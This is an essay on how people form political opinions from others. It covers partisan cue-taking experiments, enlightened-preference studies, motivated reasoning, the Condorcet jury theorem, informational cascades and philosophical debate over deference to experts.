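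People who are more likely to hear a political message are usually less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely hear almost everything, but they recognise which side a message comes from and reject it if it isn't their own. People who ignore politics would accept most messages but rarely hear any. The numbers below are only an illustration. The quiet message might be a speech about trade policy, and the loud one might be the main story on every channel for weeks.

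| Attention to politics | Quiet message | Loud message |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Middling | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| High | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |

The quiet message moves the middle group most, because its members hear a fair amount and don't reject much of it, while the loud one moves the least attentive people most. So who is easiest to persuade depends on the message, and anyone who says that propaganda mainly works on the ignorant has to explain how it reaches them. The most attentive people can also be persuaded when the leaders of every party agree, because they then have no cue to resist. Such a person might have a 0.9 chance of hearing the message and a 0.9 chance of accepting it, which gives a 0.81 chance that she changes her mind.

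Zaller couldn't observe people receiving messages, so he used tests of political knowledge as a proxy. He then estimated the chance of receiving a message and the chance of accepting it from the pattern of opinion change across the public. Quite different pairs of chances can give the same product, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for the model. The model also describes one message at a time. When two campaigns run at once, moderately informed people may hear both and end up roughly where they started.

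In this model, people resist a message mainly because they can tell it comes from the other side, and they may never find anything wrong with it. This is cue-taking, which experiments can measure directly, and it is not quite the weighing of reasons that populists have in mind.

### Following the leader

Cue-taking is hard to study because a party's supporters usually agree with it anyway. Someone who favours tax cuts may be a Republican for that reason, or may favour them because Republicans do. Donald Trump made cue-taking easier to study because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology*, Barber and Pope (2018) used his real statements in a survey experiment to test whether people would follow him in either direction, and many did. Those most likely to follow were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew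 little about politics, and even people who called themselves conservatives.

Barber and Pope then repeated the experiment in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023) to see whether Trump's position sways people less on issues they care about. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the elections, they asked the same people where they stood on each issue. They randomly presented each question with no mention of Trump, with a statement that he took the liberal side, or with a statement that he took the conservative side. They scored support as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

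Republicans who cared "not at all" about an issue moved 0.32 points in the liberal direction when they heard that Trump had taken the liberal side, equivalent to 16 in every 100 switching from opposition to support. Those who cared "very much" moved 0.22 points, or 11 in every 100. When Trump took the conservative side, those who cared very much moved more, by 0.18 points towards him, while those who didn't care moved only 0.06, which is small enough to be chance.

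So people who care about an issue seem to follow a leader more readily when he takes their party's usual side, and less readily when he doesn't. The difference between the two kinds of Republican on the liberal side is uncertain, because only 3% of all the ratings were "not at all" and the margins of error overlap a good deal. Barber and Pope can't tell whether people were following Trump or the Republican party. Respondents also had nothing to lose by their answers, so some Republicans may have just been showing that they were on Trump's side. A net shift of 11 or 16 in 100 is large for a single sentence, but it is far from showing that the public believes whatever its leader says.

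People who follow their party's leader can still be persuaded by arguments the leader opposes. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this on 4,531 Americans with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Participants either read a message, learned that their own party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite view, got both, or got neither. The leaders' positions changed people's answers, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not participants were told that the leader disagreed.

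The experiment found that people took both the leader's position and the argument into account. Suppose that the argument alone moves people 4 points one way and the leader's position alone moves them 6 points the other way. People who got both would end up about 2 points towards the leader, whereas they would end up 6 points towards him if loyalty made them ignore the argument. In *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed*, David Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024) re-ran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results, which also held up under several further checks.

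The finding counts against the strong elitist view, because people who were just mirroring their leader would have ignored the arguments. But in real politics a leader's position comes with talking points from friendly media, which the experiment left out. The experiment also made everyone read the argument, which in Zaller's terms sets the chance of receiving it close to 1. Outside a survey, a loyal Democrat may never hear the best case against her party leader's position. The signals on social media are also more confusing than those in either experiment. Arceneaux et al. (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, point out that users have to sort through cues about party, ideology, news quality and popularity at once, which is hard for adults and may be harder for teenagers.

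If people take so much from their party, it matters whether anyone can change which party they trust. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) ran survey and field experiments in the United States and found that ordinary campaign messages didn't shift party loyalty. They then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse, and to say which party they would support afterwards. Twelve per cent of partisans said they would switch when the events favoured the other party, compared with five per cent when they imagined politics continuing as usual. That seven-point gap is about as large as the biggest shifts in party loyalty that surveys have recorded in the United States. But people often misjudge what they would do in a disaster, and imagining one didn't make them more likely to actually change party.

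## Are educated people and experts more independent?

People who think that the public copies its opinions usually make an exception for the educated, and above all for experts. Some evidence supports this. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were among the likeliest to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. But elitists tend to conflate being well informed, being right and being independent.

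A medical student who has memorised her textbook is well informed and mostly right, but she got nearly all her knowledge from other people. A retired engineer who rejects relativity for a theory he worked out himself is independent but wrong. A man who gets all his politics from his sister-in-law isn't independent, but his political views are right whenever hers are.

### What would people think if they knew more?

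The elitists' best evidence comes from studies of "enlightened preferences", which estimate what people would want from government if they knew a lot about politics. The economist Bryan Caplan briefly describes the method on Econlib (2008), and *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes it more fully.

1. Interviewers ask a large sample of people which policies they support. They also test their political knowledge, with questions such as which party controls Congress, and record their income, education, race, religion, party and so on.
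2. Researchers fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their test score and their circumstances.
3. They raise each person's score to full marks, leave everything else about the person unchanged, and see what the model now predicts.
4. They average these predictions and compare the result with what people actually said.

The usual model is a logistic regression. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that someone supports a policy divided by the chance that she doesn't:

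log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × knowledge + the effects of income, education, party and so on

Suppose the model gives a woman a 40% chance of supporting a policy, and full marks would add 0.3 to her log-odds. Her chance would rise to about 47%. The same increase in log-odds would raise a man's chance from 90% to only about 92%. The method compares both of them with better-informed people who otherwise resemble them, and doesn't assume that either would come to agree with professors.

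Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from the American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. In a later book, summarised by Ahlstrom-Vij, he found that full information would change the average person's chance of supporting a policy by 12.8 percentage points, but the public's overall level of support by only 6.5 points, because some people would become more supportive and others less. The informed public would be less conservative on the environment and equal rights and more conservative about the proper limits of government, a combination that doesn't quite match either party's programme.

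Ahlstrom-Vij tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using 2017 survey data from 1,467 people. He estimated that if everyone had scored full marks, support for Remain would have risen from 49.4% to 54.5%. The estimate was 55.7% when he stopped holding party and union membership constant, and 51.9% when he also held authoritarian attitudes constant. The effect therefore ranges from 2.5 to 6.3 points, depending on what the researcher holds constant. Even the smallest increase, added to Remain's actual 48.1%, would have given it a narrow majority.

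Ahlstrom-Vij reports a simulation of six American presidential elections in which informed voters would have elected the same winners. Similar studies found that informed voters would likely have made a difference in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

### Knowledge or social class?

Well-informed people are richer, on average, and they mix with different people. The philosopher David Estlund, writing for Cato Unbound (2006), argues that one could reasonably suspect that educated people tend to have some other trait that skews the results enough to outweigh the benefits of education.

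Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients who were already at high risk. Similarly, political knowledge could improve everyone's judgement while the people who have it still judge worse than average. For example, someone who moves in affluent circles may learn political facts because her friends admire people who know them, and also pick up her friends' political attitudes. Ingham and Wiens don't claim to know that this happens, but they argue that nobody has good reason to expect well-informed voters to choose better than the rest.

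Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name a missing factor, researchers can add it to the model, and that critics who can't name one are demanding a certainty that no electoral system could offer. The second point is a fair defence of trying the method. The first is weaker, because Ingham and Wiens do name a factor, what people's friends think, and surveys rarely record it.

*What Makes People Think Like Economists* (Caplan 2001) gives some evidence against the class explanation. It found that educated people's beliefs about the economy were closer to economists', but that neither high income nor conservative ideology had this effect. The law professor Ilya Somin, at The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly says that gaps between experts and the public remain after researchers allow for income, party and ideology. But Caplan also found that men, people with secure jobs and people whose incomes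 had recently risen thought more like economists. A secure job is unlikely to teach anyone economics, so part of the gap probably comes from how well people have done in the economy.

One of Althaus's results is that full information would make the public friendlier to free markets and would change poor people's opinions the most. The political scientist Robert Erikson is unconvinced by Althaus's results, and Caplan answers him in Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. An elitist will attribute the difference between people's current and fully informed opinions to ignorance, while a populist will object that the model has given poor people the opinions of the few poor people who resemble the middle class.

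Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can choose at random who learns a fact. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used ordinary surveys and randomised experiments, and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how little of the federal budget goes on foreign aid, change what Americans want. Social class can't explain the experimental results, since the people who learned the fact were no richer on average than those who didn't. He also found that general tests of political knowledge miss much of this effect. This is a problem for the enlightened-preferences method, which relies on such tests, but it strengthens the claim that ignorance changes opinions.

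Nordhaus and Rivers cite the economists Alan Blinder and Alan Krueger, who concluded from a telephone survey of 1,002 American adults that ideology matters more for opinions on economic policy than either knowledge or self-interest does.

### Tidy opinions

Even a perfect estimate of enlightened preferences would show only that people with more knowledge want different things, not that they worked out those opinions for themselves. People who can name the Speaker of the House have usually been following politics, so they have also heard their party's positions on other issues. The congressional candidates Converse studied had much more "constraint" than the public, meaning their opinions on different issues fit together more predictably, but they could have gotten that matching set of opinions from their party.

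Ahlstrom-Vij considers the objection that his model estimates what people would think if they were more partisan, rather than better informed. He accepts that informed people are more divided along party lines but argues, following Zaller, that they choose which politicians and commentators to believe according to their own deepest values, which he thinks is a sensible division of labour. He may well be right, but they are still taking cues, so step 1 of the elitist argument applies to them too. His defence also works best for disagreements about values, such as who deserves what. It can't explain why well-informed people on opposite sides would read the same table of figures differently.

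### Kahan's experiment

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this kind of bias. They gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. They told some people that the figures came from a study of a skin-rash treatment, and others that the same figures came from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public.

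The table was hard to read correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 patients who used a cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Then 71% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 83% of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 200 is the biggest number.

People who were good with numbers did substantially better than others at interpreting figures about a skin treatment. When the figures were about guns, people's answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and his colleagues think these people accepted a first impression that suited their side and did the arithmetic only when it didn't.

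Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, which Williams describes in Nautilus as putting one's attachment to a group ahead of having accurate beliefs. He adds that people who reason this way never feel that they are doing it. It differs from mirroring because they may think very hard and find a real flaw in the evidence. But they don't look equally hard for flaws in evidence they like.

Other researchers have not always found that skill makes the bias worse. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports a similar experiment in which people favoured their own side, but those who were good with numbers did so no more than others. Kahan objected, in emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog (Gelman 2018, *Dan Kahan tells this story*), that it was misleading to call this study a failed replication, because its sample differed in size and in its spread of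 numerical skill and ideology. The objection has some force, because showing that a bias is bigger in one group than in another takes many more people than showing that it exists. A large online replication got results like Kahan's, while a study of 746 Western Europeans, on immigration, found no sign that skill with numbers drove people further apart.

It is uncertain whether skill makes political bias worse, but much clearer that skill doesn't remove it, which is a reason to doubt that clever people are exempt.

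### Politicians and forecasters

Politicians have good reason to know what their voters want, since their jobs depend on it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians about opinion in their constituencies on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Washington Monthly, put the error at over 20 percentage points for conservative politicians and several points for liberal ones. It also found that politicians seemed to learn nothing about their voters' views from campaigns and elections.

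The thousands of politicians mostly erred in the same direction, whereas independent mistakes would have largely cancelled out. They may have been listening to the same kinds of people, since affluent Americans tend to be more conservative and find it easier to make themselves heard. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a researcher also describes a large and persistent "false consensus effect," in which elites believe that the public thinks as they do. An official who wants to decide what the public may see could easily make the same mistake about what the public already believes.

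Predictions are a harder test for experts because they can be checked against what happens. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were no better than well-read people from other fields, though they easily beat students who had read a short briefing.

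Tetlock found that the worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, while those who borrowed from many views did better. The forecasters with one big idea were arguably more independent. In a later tournament that Tetlock helped run, volunteers working in teams predicted more accurately than those working alone. If independence means not taking ideas from others, it can make people's judgement worse.

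### Elite misinformation

Educated people can also be wrong together because they trust the same institutions. Some writers call the errors that respected institutions spread "elite misinformation". In *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, published in Persuasion, Williams argues that these errors rarely involve outright lies, and that journalists and officials instead report only some of the true facts and quote experts who agree with them.

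One of his examples concerns gangs who sexually exploited children in Britain. In 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reported that the offenders' ethnic mix was in line with the general population and that most were white. Other official reports and news organisations repeated this. Louise Casey, who later reviewed the evidence for the government, found that the data didn't support the claim, because the authorities hadn't recorded the offenders' ethnicity in two-thirds of cases. If 80% of the offenders in the remaining third were white, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 93%, depending on the ethnicity of the others.

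Casey found many organisations that avoided the subject for fear of appearing racist. In the three police areas with usable figures, disproportionate numbers of suspects were men from Asian backgrounds. Those figures don't establish the national pattern, for the same reason that the Home Office's didn't.

Williams, who studies misinformation, says that for years he took any talk of a disproportion to be far-right disinformation. The Home Office report and several mainstream outlets had implied that the evidence was against it, and many of the prominent people who said otherwise struck him as unreliable and racist. He was taking cues from others, which was a fairly reasonable way to form an opinion. He thinks institutions normally correct individual biases because people are fairly good at spotting and criticising the biases of others, but not when nearly everyone shares the same bias. All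 his examples of shared bias favour progressive causes because, he thinks, graduates have become more progressive. In a period when the professions leaned conservative, he would presumably have found examples that favoured conservative causes.

Williams also gives the main reply to people who conclude that established institutions are worthless. In nearly all his examples, someone inside one of these institutions found the error. When Elon Musk took up the subject of the gangs, almost all the real evidence he and others cited came from official reports and professional journalists. Williams sees no sign that alternative media have built anything comparable.

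This is probably right, but nobody seems to have counted how often each side corrects itself. Williams's list includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many went uncaught. And the correction came about five years after the report, a long time for the victims of a crime that officials had avoided looking at.

### Where the informed do better

The case for an exemption varies a great deal from one subject to another.

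| Subject | Are better-informed people more often right? | Are they more independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical questions without a political side | Yes | Yes, in that they respond to the evidence |
| Economic policy | Probably, on some questions | Unclear, since circumstances and ideology also shape their views |
| Facts that the parties fight over | Not reliably | Little sign of it |
| What voters want | Politicians are often badly wrong | No, they share the same error |
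| World events years ahead | More than novices, but not more than well-read outsiders | Varies, and borrowing ideas helps |
| Whether to follow a party leader | Doesn't apply | They are less likely to follow one leader's switches, but hold more of the party's package |

Experts do best where they get quick, clear feedback and have no side to defend. A structural engineer soon learns if her bridge moves, but a foreign policy commentator can be wrong for twenty years and still be invited to comment. An official who underestimates the public may never find out, particularly if part of the job is to decide what the public sees.

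## Is an opinion taken from others less one's own?

Converse's congressional candidates may have taken their matching opinions from their parties, and Dan Williams took his view of the British gangs from officials and newspapers. This counts against educated people only if taking opinions from others is a fault, and everybody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady as pointing out that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. It would be strange to conclude that we have no opinion of our own about whether blood circulates.

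### A patient, a fan and a recluse

A patient takes a blood pressure pill because her doctor told her to. She doesn't know how it works, but the doctor has treated her well for years, and she would get a second opinion if the pill made her ill. A fan repeats whatever his favourite podcaster said that week about interest rates, and would repeat the opposite if the podcaster said that instead. A recluse has decided on his own that radio masts cause earthquakes, and no geologist can talk him out of it.

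The table below shows whether each of them is independent in each of the three senses. Two people's errors are statistically independent when learning that one person is wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. An opinion responds to reasons if its owner would change it if they encountered good enough reasons.

| | Not caused by others | Errors independent of others' | Responsive to reasons |
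|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | No | No, she is wrong when her doctor is | Yes, to reasons for trusting the doctor |
| Fan | No | No, he is wrong when the podcaster is | No |
| Recluse | Yes, more or less | Yes | No |

An opinion is better counted as someone's own when it responds to reasons than when others didn't cause it. By the second standard, the recluse is the only independent thinker here and the patient is no better than the fan, yet hardly anyone who praises independent thinking has the recluse in mind. But it is hard to observe whether someone is responding to reasons. The patient and the fan would both tell a pollster that they trust someone who is usually right, and the difference between them shows only when that person makes a mistake. So a survey can show that people copy opinions, but not whether they copy sensibly.

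An elitist could object that this sets the bar too low, because the fan also has reasons to trust the podcaster, who is funny, sounds honest and predicted the last crash. But those reasons have little to do with being right about interest rates. A doctor has passed exams, and her patients often notice if they get worse. Nobody examines podcasters, and listeners rarely find out whether their advice on interest rates was good. So it is easier to tell whom to trust about medicine than about politics.

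Whether errors are statistically independent has little to do with whose opinion it is. It matters when we count opinions, as in an election.

### Counting votes

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth.

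Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through the smallest case, with three voters who are each right two times in three. All three are right 8 times in 27. Exactly two are right 12 times in 27, because there are three ways to choose the one who is wrong and each has a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3. So the majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, each with a chance p of being right, the formula is:

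chance of a correct majority = the sum of [n! / (h! (n − h)!)] × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for every h from (n + 1)/2 up to n

The same formula applies when voters copy leaders, if we count the leaders instead of the voters. The table assumes 101 voters, with about twenty followers per leader when there are five leaders.

| How the 101 voters decide | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
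| By copying five leaders, each right 55% of the time | 59% |
| By copying five leaders, each right 70% of the time | 84% |
| By copying one leader who is right 70% of the time | 70% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |

Copying leaders who know no more than their followers loses most of the benefit of having 101 voters. Copying five good leaders doesn't make the group less accurate, and it raises each voter's accuracy from 55% to 70%. A populist therefore only has to show that voters are fairly good at choosing whom to copy and don't all choose the same person, not that most of them study the issues. The elitist can answer with the last row, which shows that adding voters makes the result worse if they are wrong more often than right.

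Copying does more harm in a large electorate. The majority of a million independent voters, each right 55% of the time, would almost always be right, but if they all copied the same five good leaders, the majority would be right only 84% of the time.

Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, show that a better leader can make a large electorate less reliable. Suppose that voters are right 55% of the time on their own, and that a leader who is right 80% of the time sways each of them on one question in five. When the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% chance of being right, so a large electorate goes wrong whenever the leader does. Suppose instead that the leader is right only 60% of the time and that voters, sensibly, follow on only one question in twenty. When this leader is wrong, each voter still has a 0.95 × 0.55 = 52% chance of being right, so a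 large enough electorate almost always gets the right answer. A large electorate goes wrong with its leader if voters follow the leader more than about 9% of the time. With only 101 voters, the majority is about equally reliable under either leader.

All this compares copying with an independent electorate, which doesn't exist. People who never speak to each other and vote in secret still read the same reports and use the same concepts, so they tend to be wrong together. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann therefore prefer a version of the theorem in which the shared evidence is sometimes misleading. In this version, a bigger group still does better, but its chance of being right levels off at the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads people one time in six and otherwise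 points the right way, a majority of even a billion voters will be right only about 83% of the time. Even if everyone who relied on the Home Office's claim about the gangs had thought about it carefully and alone, they would all still have been wrong.

Discussion also makes people's errors more alike, because they end up with the same information, but it usually makes each person more likely to be right. Tetlock's volunteers predicted better in teams, so for them the gain in individual accuracy outweighed the harm from having more similar errors.

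Estlund argues that voters can follow the same leader and still make independent errors. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time and each of two voters agrees with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other more likely to be right. But when the leader is wrong, the two voters always agree with each other. Their errors are independent only because, when the leader is right, they are both right less often than chance would predict, by exactly enough to offset that agreement. The example proves that a shared leader doesn't have to make a vote less reliable, but real followers are unlikely to fit this pattern.

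The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether a defendant committed the crime is such a question, but whether a town should close its high street to cars depends partly on what people there want. On questions like the second, a voter who copies a reliable expert may end up voting for what the expert wants.

### Copying in a queue

In elections everyone votes at about the same time, but people often form opinions one after another and can see what others have already done. This can lead to what economists call an informational cascade, in which it makes sense for each person to ignore what she knows and follow the people ahead of her. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people deciding whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or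 bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right, say, 70% of the time, and can see the choices of everyone ahead but not their hints.

1. The first person follows her hint.
2. The second person can tell from her choice what her hint was. If his own hint agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both adopted, the third person knows that the first had a favourable hint and that the second probably did. Together these outweigh one unfavourable hint, so she adopts whatever her own hint is.
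4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so her choice tells him nothing new. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two people reject it, everyone after them does too. If they choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first, and it all begins again. With hints that are right 70% of the time, a cascade has started after two people in 79% of cases, and after ten people in nearly all of them. Writing p for the chance that a hint is right, the chance that a long queue settles on the right answer is:

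p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = (0.7 × 1.7) / (2 × 0.79) = 0.753

So the queue is right about 75% of the time however long it gets. If 101 people had pooled their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99.99% of the time.

Everyone in the queue is acting sensibly. The fiftieth person has a 70% chance of being right if she trusts her own hint and a 75% chance if she copies the people ahead of her. By copying, she responds to reasons as well as anyone could, but because she would copy whatever her hint was, her choice gives the people behind her no new information. Some of what looks like mindless copying may be sensible behaviour by individuals that leaves the crowd badly informed.

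The model also implies that herds are hard to control, because cascades break easily. A thousand people may be relying on what two people knew, so a single new piece of public evidence can be enough to make the next person use her own hint again. When hints are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 98% if about ten pieces of public evidence come out along the way, each no better than a private hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a village in New Mexico as a possible example. None of its 84 growers planted a new hybrid corn in 1945, but 60% did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

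Schumpeter noted that voters can rarely test a policy the way the villagers tasted the corn. People also conform to fit in or avoid punishment, and this conformity gets stronger as more people join. Lifelong party loyalty looks more like this kind of conformity than like a cascade. The better political example of a cascade is an American presidential primary, where voters in later states know who won in New Hampshire. The political scientist Larry Bartels, whom the three economists quote, summed up those voters' reasoning as "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong."

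A cascade also depends on people seeing each other's choices but not the reasons behind them. If everyone in the queue could see the earlier hints too, they would go on learning and a wrong trend would eventually reverse. This gives some support to Dewey's hope that discussion would improve the public's judgement. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else may defer to her and the group may never hear what the others know, so a committee may do better to hear from its most junior members before its chairman.

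### Does agreement count if people copied?

If a million people believe something, how much should that impress the rest of us? In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has given one answer, and Beth and Chad another. All three are equally good at logic, so the cheat should go with Beth and Chad. But if the cheat saw Chad copy from Beth, Chad's answer seems to add nothing, leaving only Anna's answer against Beth's.

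The philosopher Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was any good at logic. Either way, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Suppose that Beth is right 70% of the time and that Chad accepts all her right answers but catches half of her wrong ones. He then agrees with her 85% of the time, and when he does, she is right 0.70 / 0.85 = 82% of the time. If he would have copied anything she wrote, the chance that she is right stays at 70% when he agrees. Lackey accepts that mere parroting adds no evidence, but she thinks this is because the person parroting isn't thinking rationally, not because of dependence as such.

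Barnett answers with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn goes by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people go by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. The millions are rational and haven't copied each other, but the chicken is still equally likely to be male or female, because they all used the same method and were bound to agree. He concludes that an extra opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already knew.

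This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Lackey wanted. A person's agreement with a source is stronger evidence the more likely they were to disagree if the source had been wrong. The patient's trust is therefore some evidence that her doctor is good, but the fan's enthusiasm is almost no evidence about interest rates. Party supporters are somewhere in between. Some of the Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiments followed Trump in whichever direction he went, but most didn't move, so Republican support for a policy isn't just a copy of his opinion.

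### Should people think for themselves?

Immanuel Kant made the best-known case for thinking for oneself in 1784. *An Answer to the Question* defines enlightenment as leaving a childlike state in which people can't use their own understanding without someone else's direction. He thinks most people have enough understanding but are too lazy and timid to use it. They let a book replace their understanding, an adviser replace their conscience and a doctor decide their diet. As Kant puts it, "I need not think, if only I can pay." He says their self-appointed guardians encourage this by warning them that walking alone is dangerous, though they would learn to walk after a few falls.

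Kant sounds like an elitist when he says that only a few people have managed to free themselves and that all women are afraid to try. But he thinks the public will almost inevitably enlighten itself if it is free to argue in print, and he blames the guardians for much of its weakness. He also thinks that when guardians plant prejudices in the public, the public eventually won't let the guardians give them up.

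Kant's complaint about people who depend on others doesn't apply to the patient. He blames them only when they lack courage rather than understanding, and she can't judge the drug herself. He also distinguishes obeying from giving up one's judgement. An officer has to obey orders while on duty, but afterwards should be free to publish criticisms of how the army works. In the same way, the patient can take the pill and still ask in public whether doctors prescribe it too often.

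Later philosophers have mostly rejected complete self-reliance. In their *Introduction* to a collection on intellectual autonomy, Jonathan Matheson and Kirk Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker doesn't think people should try to live like that, because we know too little and have too little time. She thinks it is rational to defer to people when we have good grounds to think they are sincere and better placed to know than we are, and when we know of no serious disagreement from others. The last condition is very hard to meet on political questions such as immigration or taxes, though it is easy to meet on a settled matter such as the circulation of the blood.

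The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, goes further and argues that thinking for ourselves commits us to believing some things on authority. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can show that her own mind is reliable without relying on it, so she has to trust herself.
2. Other people's minds are like hers, so to be consistent she has to trust them to some degree too.
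3. Some people are more likely than she is to find the truth about certain subjects, and she can recognise them if she thinks conscientiously.
4. On those subjects, their belief should replace her own reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh.

The last step is the controversial one. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry you are in. She takes her main defence from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If you always follow the adviser, you are right 80% of the time. If you stick to your own view in a quarter of your disagreements, chosen at random, you are right only 75% of the time. She also cites experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash next. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, people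 tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that you can't tell which disagreements the adviser has got wrong. A patient who is allergic to penicillin can tell that her doctor is wrong if he forgets the allergy and prescribes it. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) gives the example of a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject it. Lackey adds that someone who grew up among white supremacists could conscientiously conclude that her group is the best guide to the truth, since the group taught her the beliefs she reflects with. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word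 as evidence along with everything else we know.

Zagzebski does allow a believer to decide that her church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching, and says that communities must listen to outside critics and dissenters. These safeguards are sensible, but by including them she seems to concede Lackey's point, because nobody can notice that a teaching is wrong without giving some weight to her own reasons. Lackey's view also fits better with the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, in which people gave weight to both their leader's position and the arguments against it.

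Both views require people to recognise experts, which is hardest where experts disagree. A voter who can't judge an argument about inflation probably can't judge which of two economists understands inflation better. She has to go by their degrees, job titles and reputations, and by what people she trusts think of them.

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that everyone has to rely on signs of expertise, and that doing so is rational. He thinks people who reject climate science or vaccines are mostly doing the same thing as people who accept them, but in surroundings that somebody has polluted with fake experts, journals that only look scientific and politicians who cast doubt on real researchers. Telling such people to think for themselves would make things worse, he argues, because amateurs who do their own research on a technical subject usually get it wrong. Levy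 would rather clean up the environment so that the signs of expertise point to real experts.

Levy's account of why people go wrong is humane and doesn't treat them as fools, but it probably excuses too much. A polluted environment can't explain the political bias in Kahan's experiment, since everyone in each version saw the same figures. Levy's remedy also needs someone to decide what counts as pollution. An official trying to clean up the debate about the British gangs in 2020 would have trusted the Home Office, and might have removed the claims that turned out to need investigating.

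## Why do people think that others are easier to sway than they are?

Officials who want to remove bad information from what the public reads usually expect it to mislead other people and not themselves, and most people make the same assumption. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He hypothesized that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than it affects them, and that they sometimes act on that expectation. A message can therefore have consequences even if it persuades nobody.

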